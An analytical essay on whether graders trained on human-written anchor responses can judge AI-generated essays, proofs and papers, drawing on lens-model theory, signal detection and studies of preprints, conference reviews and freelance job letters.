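# Whether training graders on human work prepares them to grade AI-generated expert work

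## How graders are trained with example responses, and why AI work raises a new question

Essays, proofs, research papers and other open-ended work have no answer key, so someone has to read them and judge their quality. Two readers with the same instructions often disagree, and testing organisations have spent decades working out how to reduce that disagreement. Their main tool is the anchor response, a piece of work whose score experts have agreed on and that graders study to learn what the score means. Nearly all anchor responses come from people, because until recently people wrote everything that graders read. Graders now also read work by AI systems, and it is unclear whether training on human work prepares them to grade it.

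### From rubric to live scoring

The procedure is easiest to follow in American school testing, where contractors hire graders by the thousand. Data Recognition Corporation's *Handscoring Requirements and Process* describes the usual sequence, which starts with a rubric, the written description of what earns each score. Committees of educators and state education officials apply the rubric to a broad range of real student responses and agree on a score for each, a step called range-finding. The company's specialists record the reasons for every decision and compile the results into a scoring guide, which typically has several anchor responses for each score point, with notes on why each earned its score.

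Trainees learn the rubric and the anchor responses together. *Training Packets* (2008), from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), describes how this works in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US government survey of what school pupils know. The trainer reads out the question and the description of each score level, and the group then goes through the anchor responses before trying any practice papers. Practice responses come in sets of ten to twenty. Each trainee scores the set alone and then compares the results with the agreed scores. At the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produces the GRE test for graduate-school applicants, the leader asks the group for its scores on each response and explains the agreed one. A meeting in which graders score anchor responses, see the agreed scores and discuss the differences is called a calibration session.

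An accuracy check follows. Trainees score a further set, and those who fall short of the required accuracy never touch a live response.

Graders are still monitored after they pass. Data Recognition Corporation mixes pre-scored responses, indistinguishable from the rest, into each grader's queue and compares the grader's scores with the agreed ones. In one example in ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), about one response in twenty is pre-scored; in another, where human graders work only once a year, it is one in ten. Team leaders also reread a sample of each grader's work, and a second grader independently scores some responses. Graders' standards can drift, so trainers periodically have them review the anchors. NCES's *Calibration* prescribes a new set of about 10 to 20 papers after any sustained break, including lunch.

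Much of this monitoring is a hunt for severity, a grader's tendency to score everything lower or higher than other graders do. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, describe a second common fault, in which a grader keeps to the middle of the scale and avoids both ends. They estimate severity with a standard statistical model:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − τ − δ − β_k

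P_k is the probability that a grader awards score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below it. The odds of the higher score rise with the writer's ability θ and fall with the grader's severity τ, the task's difficulty δ and the threshold β_k for reaching score k. Once a testing programme has estimated τ, it can adjust for a harsh grader. But this form of the model has a single τ for each grader, whoever the writer is. If a grader is strict with students but generous with smooth AI-generated prose, the model would combine the two severities into one unless an analyst added a term for the source of the text.

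### What the training achieves on human work

Attali (2016), in *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*, tested a simpler version of this training. Attali recruited 48 people without substantial grading experience through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person scored 20 essays from a college-level writing test on a six-point scale and saw the correct score immediately after each one. The session had no expert leader or discussion and took 32 minutes on average. The scores on these same 20 essays also determined who passed. An exact match earned three points and a miss by one score level earned one. Passing required 38 points, which a person could get with ten exact matches and eight one-level misses. Eighteen people passed, and 14 of them then scored 100 more essays without feedback.

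Attali compared their scores with those of 16 experienced graders, who had each worked on this test for at least nine months and scored thousands of its essays.

| Measure over 100 essays | 14 newly trained graders | 16 experienced graders |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation with the experts' average score | .77 | .88 |
| Spread (standard deviation) of graders' mean scores | .23 | .30 |
| Share of score variance from differences between essays | 62% | 64% |
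| Share from differences in graders' severity | 5% | 10% |
| Remaining variance | 34% | 27% |

The newcomers' scores on individual essays were noisier than the experts'. As a group, the newcomers were no harsher or more lenient, and they differed less among themselves in severity. The experts' correlations in the first row are slightly inflated because their own scores went into the average. Attali also compared both groups' scores with the same writers' scores on a second essay and on a test of reading and verbal reasoning, and the two groups did about equally well on both comparisons. The newcomers' scores followed essay length less closely than the experts' did, which is surprising because length is an obvious thing for an unqualified grader to rely on.

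The result is striking for half an hour's work, but it partly reflects selection, since fewer than 40% of the recruits passed. Attali also had no untrained comparison group, and concedes that the successful trainees may have learned nothing of value and only applied abilities they already had. As counterevidence, Attali cites a 1961 study by Carlton, Diederich and French, in which 53 readers from several professions graded 300 essays on a nine-point scale without training. Every essay received at least five different grades, and 94% received seven or more. In Attali's study, the 14 newcomers' scores for each essay fell within three adjacent points, and they agreed unanimously on 23 of the 100 essays. The comparison is loose because Attali had fewer graders, used a shorter scale and had already excluded the weakest recruits, but the difference is large enough that feedback probably explains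 some of it.

Attali (2020) later provided better evidence on that point in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*. In two experiments, newly trained graders who received immediate feedback on about a quarter of the responses they graded were more accurate than those who received none. *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training* (2020) points out that most knowledge of grader training comes from experiments on short-term effects, so it is less certain how long such gains last.

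### The assumption behind the anchors

Attali's explanation of the 2016 result is directly relevant to grading AI work. The trainees spent under five minutes on the task materials before they began to score, so they can hardly have learned much about the scoring guide and had to rely on what they already knew as readers and writers. The feedback probably helped them match their own sense of quality to the six-point scale. On this account, graders learn the scale from the anchors, but their sense of quality comes from years of reading other people's writing. If that sense were wrong about machine writing, twenty more human essays would do little to correct it.

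The 100 essays that graders scored after training were also very similar to the 20 they trained on, since both sets answered the same question and came from the same pool of examinees. Success in training predicted success afterwards (the correlation was .73 among those who passed), as one would hope with such similar essays. Attali notes that working graders train on a few essay questions and then score answers to others, but the experiment did not test even that modest step.

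Anchor-based training therefore rests on the assumption that new work will resemble the anchors in the kinds of errors it contains, how style relates to substance, and how widely quality varies. This assumption is usually safe with a stable population of human writers.

ETS comes close to stating the assumption. It advises testing programmes to choose anchors that cover the variety of response types and reflect the test-taking population, and to build accuracy checks from the kinds of response graders will see. It notes that the way people respond may change and make some anchors obsolete. But it considers only variety among human responses, in accent, native language, sentence structure, length and approach to the question. It also recommends anchors for atypical responses, meaning ones that are off-topic or impossible to score. An AI-generated essay is on topic, can be scored and has the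 expected shape, so the grader has no reason to call a supervisor.

Ordinary monitoring might not reveal that graders are misjudging AI work. Planted responses test whether graders still agree with the anchors, but if all of them are human work, they can't show whether graders score AI work accurately. Double scoring tests whether graders agree with each other. Two graders who learned from the same anchors may well make the same mistake about an AI-generated essay, and their agreement would then be mistaken for accuracy. ETS cautions that agreement between graders cannot confirm that they are using the rubric as intended. To find a shared mistake, a programme would need to plant AI responses whose true quality experts had established by a more thorough method.

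### Three ways AI work may differ

AI work can contain errors that graders trained on human work may not recognize. Weak student essays usually have visible flaws, such as poor grammar, underdeveloped paragraphs, or an argument that strays from the question, and graders learn these signs by studying anchor responses from the bottom of the scale. An AI response can have none of these flaws and still contain a faulty step in smoothly written reasoning or cite an article that does not exist. *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), from the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which issues joint rules for Britain's exam boards, already warns teachers about answers that seem convincing but contain incorrect information, and about fake references to books and articles.

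Rubrics can make this worse. One of ETS's sample rubrics gives its top score to a well-articulated response that conveys its meaning clearly, and a fluent essay with a false argument could meet that description. A grader who has only practised comparing essays with anchors may never think to check a source or rework a derivation.

Graders infer quality partly from features they can see quickly, such as polish or a confident tone. This is reasonable as long as those features go along with good thinking, a relationship known as cue validity. The two often go together in student essays, since students who write good sentences tend to argue well too.

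ETS's automated scoring program, e-rater, is a small example of what happens when the relationship changes. It counts errors of grammar, usage and mechanics, and measures organisation and word length. ETS developed and calibrated it on human essays, and its scores on human essays agree well with human graders' scores. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) used e-rater to score 2,000 essays from ten language models of 2023 and 2024. They had professional GRE graders score the same essays without knowing that a machine had written them. E-rater's average score was higher than the graders' for all ten models. The difference was 0.3 to 0.8 points on the six-point scale for nine models and 2.2 points for the tenth, an early version of Meta's Llama. Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to the essays' nearly flawless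 language and shallow meaning.

The graders had been trained on human essays, and the polish evidently influenced their scores less than it influenced the program's. This is some reason for optimism about training graders on human work, but not proof. The study had no independent measure of the essays' quality, so the graders may also have been too generous, though less so than the program.

Range-finding committees set the boundaries between scores where human work differs. AI responses may all fall on the same side of a boundary. Graders would then agree perfectly, but their scores would be nearly useless for telling one response from another, a problem known as score compression. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three readers scored 24 essays from four language models, and all 72 of their spelling ratings were the maximum.

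These failures need different remedies. A grader who learns to look up references still can't distinguish between AI responses if the rubric gives them all the same score. A finer scale would not stop a grader from mistaking a confident tone for knowledge.

### Scoring a student and scoring a system

A grader may meet AI work in two different situations. In the first, a student hands in an essay and the score is supposed to describe the student. If a chatbot wrote the essay, its quality is irrelevant. Under JCQ's rules, students earn no credit for passages reproduced from an AI tool, even if they acknowledge them, and passing such work off as their own is malpractice. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), an advice note from England's exams regulator, treats such malpractice as a threat to validity because the work no longer reflects what the student knows.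 (Ofqual allows for qualifications in which skill with AI tools is part of what the exam measures.) The useful skill for a grader here is origin detection, or telling whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

In the other situation, somebody wants to know how good an AI system is, or whether a particular proof or report from it is sound. Everyone may know where the work came from, and nobody has broken a rule. The grader then needs to be good at error detection, which means finding what is wrong in the text, whoever or whatever wrote it. A grader can be good at spotting AI use and poor at error detection, or the reverse. The two tasks also compete for time, and Ofqual warns that moderators who concentrate too much on spotting AI use may give less attention to the rest of their job.

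Most studies in which trained graders or teachers assess AI text focus on student work. In most of the earlier research on educational writing that Park and Han review, teachers rate chatbot essays against students' essays or try to tell them apart. The essays are mostly short school or university assignments, where a wrong claim does little harm and nobody expects the grader to verify it. Such studies can show how graders trained on human work respond to AI prose, but they provide much less evidence about whether a mathematician would find the bad step in a long AI proof, or whether a reviewer would notice that an experiment in an AI-generated paper does not support its conclusion.

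The study by Zhong and colleagues falls between the two settings. They used a student exam and its graders to measure language models, but they were also concerned about cheating and tested software for detecting AI essays. Their graders had the full professional training and scored essays written by AI, so the study is one of the more direct tests of whether that training carries over to AI work, though only for essays of about 500 words.

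## A model of why the training might not carry over

The lens model describes how people infer something they can't observe directly, such as the quality of an essay, from features they can observe, called cues. Egon Brunswik developed it from an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider to explain how people perceive the size and distance of objects. The model explains how graders could do well on human work but badly on AI work, even while grading both exactly as they learned to.

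### Cues and their validity

*Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) compares cues to a lens through which a person judges something they can't observe directly. On one side of the lens, each cue correlates more or less strongly with the truth, and on the other, the person gives each cue more or less weight. Accuracy is the correlation between judgment and truth over many cases. The paper uses the example of a 1955 study in which Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQs of 78 patients from four features of each patient's responses to an inkblot test. The median correlation between the psychologists' estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

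Researchers measure cue validity as the correlation between a cue and true quality across a body of work. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, gives provisional figures for cues to distance in magazine photographs. An object's height in the picture correlated about 0.6 with its real distance, while brightness correlated about 0.2. These figures depend on the photographs as much as on the cues. In pictures taken straight down from an aircraft, height in the frame would be no guide to distance. Similarly, the validity of polish as a cue to quality may be very different in a language model's essays than in students' essays.

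Brunswik held that a well-adjusted perceiver relies most on the most valid cues, but that people can rely on a cue more than its validity justifies, as they probably do with social stereotypes. A test of skill can also mislead when the cues change. During the Second World War, recruits took a depth-perception test in which they lined up rods at equal distances, and almost the only cue to depth was the difference between their two eyes' views. The results did not correlate appreciably with flyers' performance in tasks such as landing an aeroplane. Brunswik attributed this to the test and the real task having almost no cues in common. Similarly, a grader who passes an accuracy check on human essays has shown skill with one particular set of cues.

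### A worked example

Suppose that graders of human work use two cues, polish and checked reasoning, meaning what they find when they test some of the steps for themselves. Each cue has a validity of 0.6, and the two correlate 0.3 with each other. If both cues and quality are in standard deviations, the best weight for each cue is

(0.6 − 0.3 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.46

The subtraction corrects for the overlap between the cues, so graders don't count the same information twice. Graders who learn these weights by studying enough human-work anchors will produce judgments that correlate 0.74 with quality, a higher correlation than either cue has alone.

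The same graders now grade AI work. Checked reasoning still correlates with quality at 0.6, but polish, though it varies as much as before, correlates with neither quality nor reasoning. Half the variance in the graders' judgments is now noise, so the correlation between their judgments and quality drops to 0.6/√2, or about 0.42. Graders who learned new weights would ignore polish, which would raise that correlation to 0.60.

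| Weights the grader uses | Correlation with quality, human work | Correlation with quality, AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Learned on human work (0.46 on each cue) | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Relearned on AI work (0 on polish, 0.60 on reasoning) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The relearned weights are worse for human work, because polish is evidence of quality there. A grader scoring a mix of human and AI work would ideally switch between the two sets of weights, but this is difficult under blind scoring because the grader doesn't know which kind of work they are scoring.

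The numbers are invented, and testing whether polish has really lost its validity would take data from large collections of papers. But the example shows that graders' accuracy can collapse even when they remain careful and remember their training.

### What retraining could repair

A formula known as the lens model equation divides the loss into parts. In the simple case where whatever the cues leave unexplained in quality is unrelated to whatever they leave unexplained in the judgments, it is

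accuracy = G × R_e × R_s

R_e is how well the cues predict quality when weighted ideally. G is how closely the grader's weights match the ideal ones, and R_s is how consistently the grader applies them. For a perfectly consistent grader, G × R_e × R_s in the example is 1 × 0.74 × 1 on human work and 0.71 × 0.60 × 1 on AI work. Retraining can't reverse the fall from 0.74 to 0.60, because one of the cues no longer carries information. The further fall to 0.42 comes from outdated weights, which new anchors might correct.

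Real judges are less consistent than the grader in the example. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks and found averages of 0.55 for accuracy and about 0.8 for both matching and consistency. With a consistency of 0.80, accuracy in the example would be about 0.60 on human work and 0.34 on AI work. Two such graders with the same weights and unrelated lapses would correlate 0.64 with each other on both kinds of work. Double scoring would therefore show no change in agreement when graders moved from human to AI work, although their accuracy would fall by almost half.

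Experience doesn't help much either. Once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences between tasks, experts applied their weights more consistently than novices did, which helps only if the weights are right, but the experts' weights matched the task no better than the novices' did.

Graders may be able to learn new weights. In the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth could compare before and after practice, accuracy rose by 0.18 on average over about a hundred trials. People improved more when someone told them how the cues related to the truth, while learning only the right answer after each judgment showed no benefit. If that holds for grading, a calibration session that uses model outputs as anchors should explain that polish is uninformative in model outputs, since agreed scores alone may not be enough.

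This should be treated with caution because about four-fifths of the tasks were laboratory exercises, and Attali's experiments with essay graders found that immediate feedback improved accuracy. Feedback can also teach graders that they are scoring everything too high, an improvement that a correlation does not measure.

*Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people new to a task first followed the most noticeable cues, regardless of how valid they were, and moved towards the valid ones with experience. A grader can notice polish from the opening sentence but has to work to find out whether the reasoning holds. Graders moving from human to AI work also have to unlearn the weights they gave to cues in human work.

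### Wrong order and inflated level

So far the example has covered only how graders rank the work. Now suppose that AI responses are also one standard deviation more polished than human ones throughout, but no better in quality. Graders with the old weights will score them 0.46 of a standard deviation higher. If a standard deviation of quality is worth one point on a six-point scale, the AI responses gain nearly half a point from polish alone.

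The two harms can occur separately. If every AI response were equally polished, the old weights would add the same bonus to each, and the order would be as good as relearned weights could make it (0.60). The order gets worse when polish varies among AI responses for reasons unrelated to quality. An average bonus doesn't affect a comparison of two equally polished AI systems, but it could reverse a comparison between an AI system and a person, or give weak work a passing score. A testing programme that knew the size of the bonus could subtract it, but this would not correct the order of the responses.

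Even on human work, two sets of scores can correlate highly and still differ a good deal in level. Wang and Engelhard (2017), in *Using a Multifocal Lens Model and Rasch Measurement Theory*, compared 20 trained graders with a panel of three experts on 100 essays by American seventh-graders. They estimated each student's writing proficiency once from the experts' scores and once from the graders', using a model much like Jiao and colleagues' severity model. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.94, but they were within half a unit of each other for only 35% of the students. The graders' estimate was more than half a unit lower for 44% of the students and more than half a unit higher for 21%.

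This sounds worse than it is, because half a unit is a narrow margin when proficiency had a standard deviation of about three units, and the three experts' scores also contain some error. More relevant here, the graders used the scale for language and conventions much as the experts did, but on ideas and organisation they gave the top score to 10% of the work, while the experts gave it to only 4%. In this programme at least, training had brought the graders' scoring closer to the experts' on the surface of the writing than on its substance.

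### Sensitivity and willingness to flag

Graders often have to give a verdict instead of a score, such as whether a proof is sound or whether a paper needs correction. The share of flawed work a grader catches is a poor measure of skill on its own, because any grader can raise it by flagging more work.

Suppose a grader flags 60% of flawed work and 10% of sound work. After a training course, the same grader flags 75% of flawed work and 22% of sound work. The course appears to have worked, since the grader now catches a quarter more of the flawed pieces. Signal detection theory, a standard framework for yes-or-no judgments, gives a different answer. It treats each piece of work as arousing some degree of suspicion, and the grader as flagging whatever passes a threshold. Flawed work arouses more suspicion on average, but the bell curves for flawed and sound work overlap. Sensitivity, or d′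 (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of flawed work flagged) − z(share of sound work flagged)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Before the course, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.53. Afterwards it is 0.67 − (−0.77), or about 1.45. The grader has become more willing to flag work but no better at telling flawed work from sound. A grader who learned nothing and only lowered their threshold until they flagged 22% of sound work would have caught about 78% of the flawed work.

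Someone has to investigate every flag, and how much of that work is wasted depends on how common flaws are. If 100 of 1,000 papers were flawed, the grader would raise 150 flags before the course, of which 40% would be correct. After the course, the grader would raise 273 flags, of which 27% would be correct.

This distinction parallels the one between level and order. If all AI work is smoother than human work by the same amount, all of it arouses less suspicion. Graders will then flag less of both the flawed and the sound work, but their sensitivity will not fall. A warning to be stricter with AI work could correct this. If smoothness instead varies independently of soundness, the curves for flawed and sound work spread out and overlap more. Sensitivity then falls, and being stricter will not restore it.

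### Why polish may be hard to ignore

In the lens model, a grader's reliance on polish is a habit that made sense for human work. Research on processing fluency, the ease with which the mind takes in information, suggests that the habit may have a more basic cause. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) draws on this research to criticise how people evaluate language models. People are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easy to process, and that ease can come from things unrelated to truth, such as repetition or a familiar accent. The paper connects this with the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgments of particular qualities. A reader who finds a text pleasant to read may rate its accuracy higher without checking it.

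If so, polish adds to the score directly and also affects how the grader perceives the other cue. A grader may sincerely give style no weight and still find a faulty step convincing because it reads smoothly. The "checked reasoning" in the worked example would then partly reflect polish, and polish would still affect the accuracy score in a rubric that scores style separately.

A programme also cannot rely on graders to report whether style sways them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which applies the lens model to people's judgments of AI responses, notes that people have real but only partial insight into the weights they use. The paper also cautions that a mismatch between stated and actual weights need not mean self-deception, since inconsistent judgment or a researcher's poor choice of cues can also cause it. It is safer to estimate the weights from many judgments of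 work in which the cues vary.

It is less clear how far the fluency research applies to expert grading. Elangovan and colleagues' position paper argues from earlier psychology and includes no new experiment on graders. The effect it describes is a mental shortcut, which matters most when someone has no better evidence. A mathematician who has found a counterexample to a lemma, for example, is unlikely to believe the lemma because it is well phrased.

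### Why the training might carry over anyway

The argument for transfer starts with that mathematician. If graders learn from anchors to verify claims and retrace arguments, they have learned a procedure that applies to any text, whoever wrote it. The quality of the prose doesn't change whether a step is false.

The lens model supports this argument, up to a point. The better a grader checks the reasoning, the less polish can add, even on human work. Suppose thorough checking raises the validity of the reasoning cue from 0.6 to 0.9, while polish stays at 0.6 and the two cues correlate (at 0.54) only because both reflect quality. The best weights on human work are then about 0.81 for reasoning and 0.16 for polish. If polish becomes uninformative in AI work, the accuracy of a grader using these weights falls only from 0.91 to 0.88, and relearning the weights would bring it to 0.90. One standard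 deviation of extra polish inflates scores by just 0.16. With a perfect check, polish would get no weight, so changes in polish would not affect the scores.

Elangovan and colleagues' remedy for the fluency problem is consistent with this model. They recommend that evaluators divide a text into individual factual claims and check each one, so that they are less influenced by how easily the whole text reads. Graders can do this without having seen AI work before.

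It is doubtful whether training on human-work anchors produces graders who check the reasoning. In the original example, the scores of a trainee who read only for polish would correlate 0.6 with quality on human work, and so would the scores of a trainee who looked only at the reasoning. Both would therefore pass an accuracy check built from human essays at about the same rate. On AI work, the first trainee would be guessing, while the second would be as accurate as before. Checking the reasoning also takes longer, so trainees who can match the agreed scores without doing it have good reason to skip it.

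Even a grader who checks the work may look in the wrong places. Practice on human work teaches graders where human writers tend to go wrong, and they may reasonably skip the steps that human writers seldom get wrong. If AI systems make errors in those steps, the checking cue would be less valid for AI work, and even a grader who gave no weight to style would miss errors. The case for transfer therefore requires that graders verify the work and that their checks cover the errors AI systems make.

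### Predictions that separate the two views

One test is to rewrite a response so that it reads better while every claim and argument stays the same. Graders who rely on style will raise their scores, while those who rely on checking should barely change theirs. The size of the rise estimates how much weight graders give to polish. To test verdicts the same way, a researcher can plant the same flaw in a rough and a smooth version of a text, include sound versions of both, and count how often graders flag each of the four. If smooth prose interferes with error detection, d′ will be lower for the smooth texts. If graders flag fewer smooth texts, flawed and sound alike, but d′ does not change, the prose has only made them more lenient.

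One way to test this is to have two groups score the same AI work, one trained on human-work anchors and the other on model-output anchors, and compare both sets of scores with a more thorough assessment. If human anchors leave graders dependent on style, the second group should do clearly better, as in the difference between 0.60 and 0.42. If the first group already checks the right things, the gap should be closer to that between 0.90 and 0.88. This test is more informative than comparing accuracy on human and AI work, because some decline is expected even from graders with ideal weights, as in the fall from 0.74 to 0.60, and correlations also shrink when the responses differ little in quality.

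A large gap could still have two causes. Graders trained with model-output anchors might have learned to discount polish, or they might have learned where AI errors tend to occur. Repeating the rewriting test on both groups would help to distinguish these. If they had learned to discount polish, the rewrite would affect their scores less than those of the group trained on human work. If they had only learned where to look, they would find more of the planted errors typical of AI systems, but a smoother style would still raise their scores.

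## Evidence from paper archives that polish has stopped signalling quality

The worked example assumed that polish has no connection with quality in AI work. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested something close to that assumption on research papers. They collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv (mathematics, physics, computer science and related fields), 676,000 from SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities) and 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology). Papers in more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely to if they were AI-assisted.

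### Measuring AI use, style and quality

Preprints carry no reliable record of who used a chatbot, so Kusumegi and colleagues inferred it from vocabulary. They took abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. For every later abstract they estimated α, the share of sentences that AI had modified. If a sentence has probability P under the human word frequencies and Q under the AI ones, its probability in a mixed abstract is

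(1 − α)P + αQ

The estimate is the α that makes the abstract's sentences most probable. A preprint posted after December 2022 counted as AI-assisted if its α was above 0.1.

For style, they reversed the sign of the Flesch Reading Ease score, a standard readability formula, so that higher numbers mean harder text:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

This measure is a crude stand-in for polish, because a clumsy abstract full of jargon scores higher than a clear one in short words. Kusumegi and colleagues chose it because earlier research had linked complex scientific prose with citations and perceived merit.

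Their proxy for quality was whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue by June 2024.

### A real but small reversal

Kusumegi and colleagues' coefficients imply roughly the following changes in the odds of publication when complexity rises by 20 points. The last two columns come from models that control for a preprint's field and posting month.

| Archive | Without AI | AI-assisted | Without AI, adjusted | AI-assisted, adjusted |
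|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +8% | −16% | +4% | −4% |
| bioRxiv | +4% | −8% | +4% | −4% |
| SSRN | +17% | −10% | +13% | −6% |

These effects are small for such a large change in style. Adding 20 points takes about 20 more words per sentence or a quarter of a syllable more per word. Even in papers written without AI, complexity was a far weaker cue to quality than polish was in the worked example, where the correlation was 0.6, so a reviewer who lost this cue would lose little. The slopes are statistically significant largely because the samples are so big.

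The adjusted columns also weaken the claim of a reversal. Complexity was clearly a worse sign of quality in AI-assisted papers than in other papers, since the difference is statistically significant in every archive. But it may not have been a bad sign, because the adjusted slopes for AI-assisted papers are hard to distinguish from zero.

Kusumegi and colleagues repeated the analysis on 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. The comparison is cleaner in some ways, because every paper was in roughly the same field, had the same deadline and received ratings (about 28,000 in all). They found the same pattern. Papers that scored 20 points higher on complexity tended to have ratings about 0.10 higher if written without AI and 0.06 lower if AI-assisted, on a scale from 1 to 10.

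Longer words, promotional words and present participial clauses (phrases built on an "-ing" verb) also predicted success in papers without AI and failure in AI-assisted ones. Sentence length showed a much weaker contrast, so the effect comes mainly from vocabulary. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and found that vocabulary became sharply more complex in 2024 while sentence structure became simpler. A score that adds word length to sentence length can hide such a change, which is another reason to measure vocabulary and sentence structure separately.

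### Were the reviewers fooled?

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language "often disguises weak scientific contributions", but their own result makes this hard to accept as it stands. Reviewers and editors decide both publication and conference ratings. If complex prose had disguised weak work from them, complex AI-assisted papers should have done better.

The graders in the worked example could not have produced a reversal. They gave polish and checked reasoning equal weight, so their scores would change with polish in proportion to 1 + r, where r is the correlation between polish and reasoning. Since r cannot be less than −1, their scores could not fall as polish rose. If the reversal is real, reviewers must have given more weight to substance than to style, or counted this kind of style against a paper.

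Those two explanations have different implications for grading. Reviewers who saw through the prose to a weak experiment were detecting errors. But if reviewers marked a paper down because they recognised a chatbot's vocabulary, they were judging its origin and would have marked down sound papers too. The archives don't show which happened. They also don't show how well complex prose predicts a paper's quality, because Kusumegi and colleagues could observe only people's judgments of the papers. Without an independent measure of quality, reviewers may even have overrated AI-assisted papers in general.

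Another possible explanation is that, within the AI-assisted group, complexity partly measures how much of the abstract a chatbot wrote. AI-assisted abstracts were more complex on average, and on arXiv they had about twice the share of participial clauses. If the heaviest chatbot users also had the weakest papers, perhaps because they were in a hurry, complexity would predict rejection even if reviewers ignored it. The regressions do not rule this out because they classify papers only as AI-assisted or not.

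Authors also did not adopt AI at random. Those who struggle with English have more to gain from a chatbot, and their papers may differ in other ways that affect publication. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI-assisted abstracts were more complex both among authors with Asian names and among those with White names, but they did not repeat their comparison of publication outcomes within each group.

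Detection is imperfect. On a sample of arXiv papers, α correlated 0.64 with the scores of GPTZero, a commercial detector, but its correlation with a second detector was only 0.15 to 0.30 across the archives. The main analysis used only abstracts. In arXiv papers whose introductions the team could extract, α for the introduction correlated 0.59 with α for the abstract and was usually lower. Random errors of this kind would make the difference between the groups look smaller. Systematic error is more worrying because authors who heavily edit a chatbot's text escape detection. The AI-assisted group therefore contains mostly authors who left the chatbot's vocabulary in place, and they may also be less careful researchers.

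### Papers written with newer models

The data end in June 2024, before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Kusumegi and colleagues caution that better systems could strengthen, change or reverse the pattern. Later studies mostly address the simpler question of whether AI-assisted papers do worse overall.

Machine-learning conferences seem to accept fewer papers with AI-like writing, especially at the extreme. *MELD* (2026), which introduces a new detector, reports that acceptance rates at ICLR hardly varied across nine-tenths of submissions but were lower for the tenth with the most AI-like abstracts. That tenth had a rate of 34.8% in 2024, against about 40% in the middle of the range, and 39.2% in 2025, against about 43%. Using a different detector, *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) also finds higher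 AI-detection scores among papers that ICLR and NeurIPS, another large conference, did not accept. The drop in the top tenth could arise because reviewers penalise unmistakable chatbot prose or because the heaviest users of AI do the weakest research.

The most recent data come from *Organization Science*, which received 6,957 submissions in the period its editors analyse in *More Versus Better* (2026). The editors describe a growing burden of low-quality AI-augmented papers, many of which fail at the first editorial screen. According to The Brighter Side of News' *AI is flooding peer review*, the data run to February 2026, and papers with heavier AI use were rejected more often and were harder to read. The editors treat difficult prose as a fault, whereas in Kusumegi and colleagues' analysis it was a traditional sign of merit.

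By contrast, *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examines 69,209 health-informatics articles and concludes that AI-assisted writing is not simply a marker of lower-quality work. The articles were all in PubMed, the main index of medical literature, so the sample leaves out papers that journals rejected.

Reviewers' decisions are also becoming a poorer record of human judgment. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reports that the use of AI to write ICLR reviews almost doubled in a year. A low rating for an AI-assisted paper may now partly reflect a chatbot's opinion.

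### Job letters before and after AI

Hiring provides a better test of whether a cue predicts quality, because an employer who has read an application later finds out how well the person worked. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. Applicants on the site name a price and write a short letter. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score the letters on nine criteria, giving double weight to the five that concerned how closely a letter fitted the job.

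| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a letter one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in a hired worker's chance of a five-star completion, per point of letter score | +1.7 percentage points | about 0 |
| Standard deviation of letter scores (0 to 18) | 2.96 | 4.63 |

Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-fitting letters and were more likely to complete the job with five stars. Employers could not observe this effort directly, so the letter was useful as a sign of it. In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that writes the letter for the worker. Letters from this tool scored 11.9 on average in the later period, compared with 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT, and the tool's letters that took longer scored lower. Effort still predicted good work, but employers could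 no longer infer it from the letter. Scores varied more than before, so the letters had not all become alike.

The later figure for five-star completions rests on only 1,659 hired workers, compared with 8,185 earlier, but the smaller sample does not explain the drop, because the figure's margin of error extends only to about half a percentage point per point of letter score, well short of 1.7. Selection is a more serious problem, because only hired workers have ratings. Someone hired despite a poor letter probably has other strengths, which hides some of the letter's value. This effect would have been stronger in the earlier period, when employers relied more on letters, so it is unlikely to have caused the decline.

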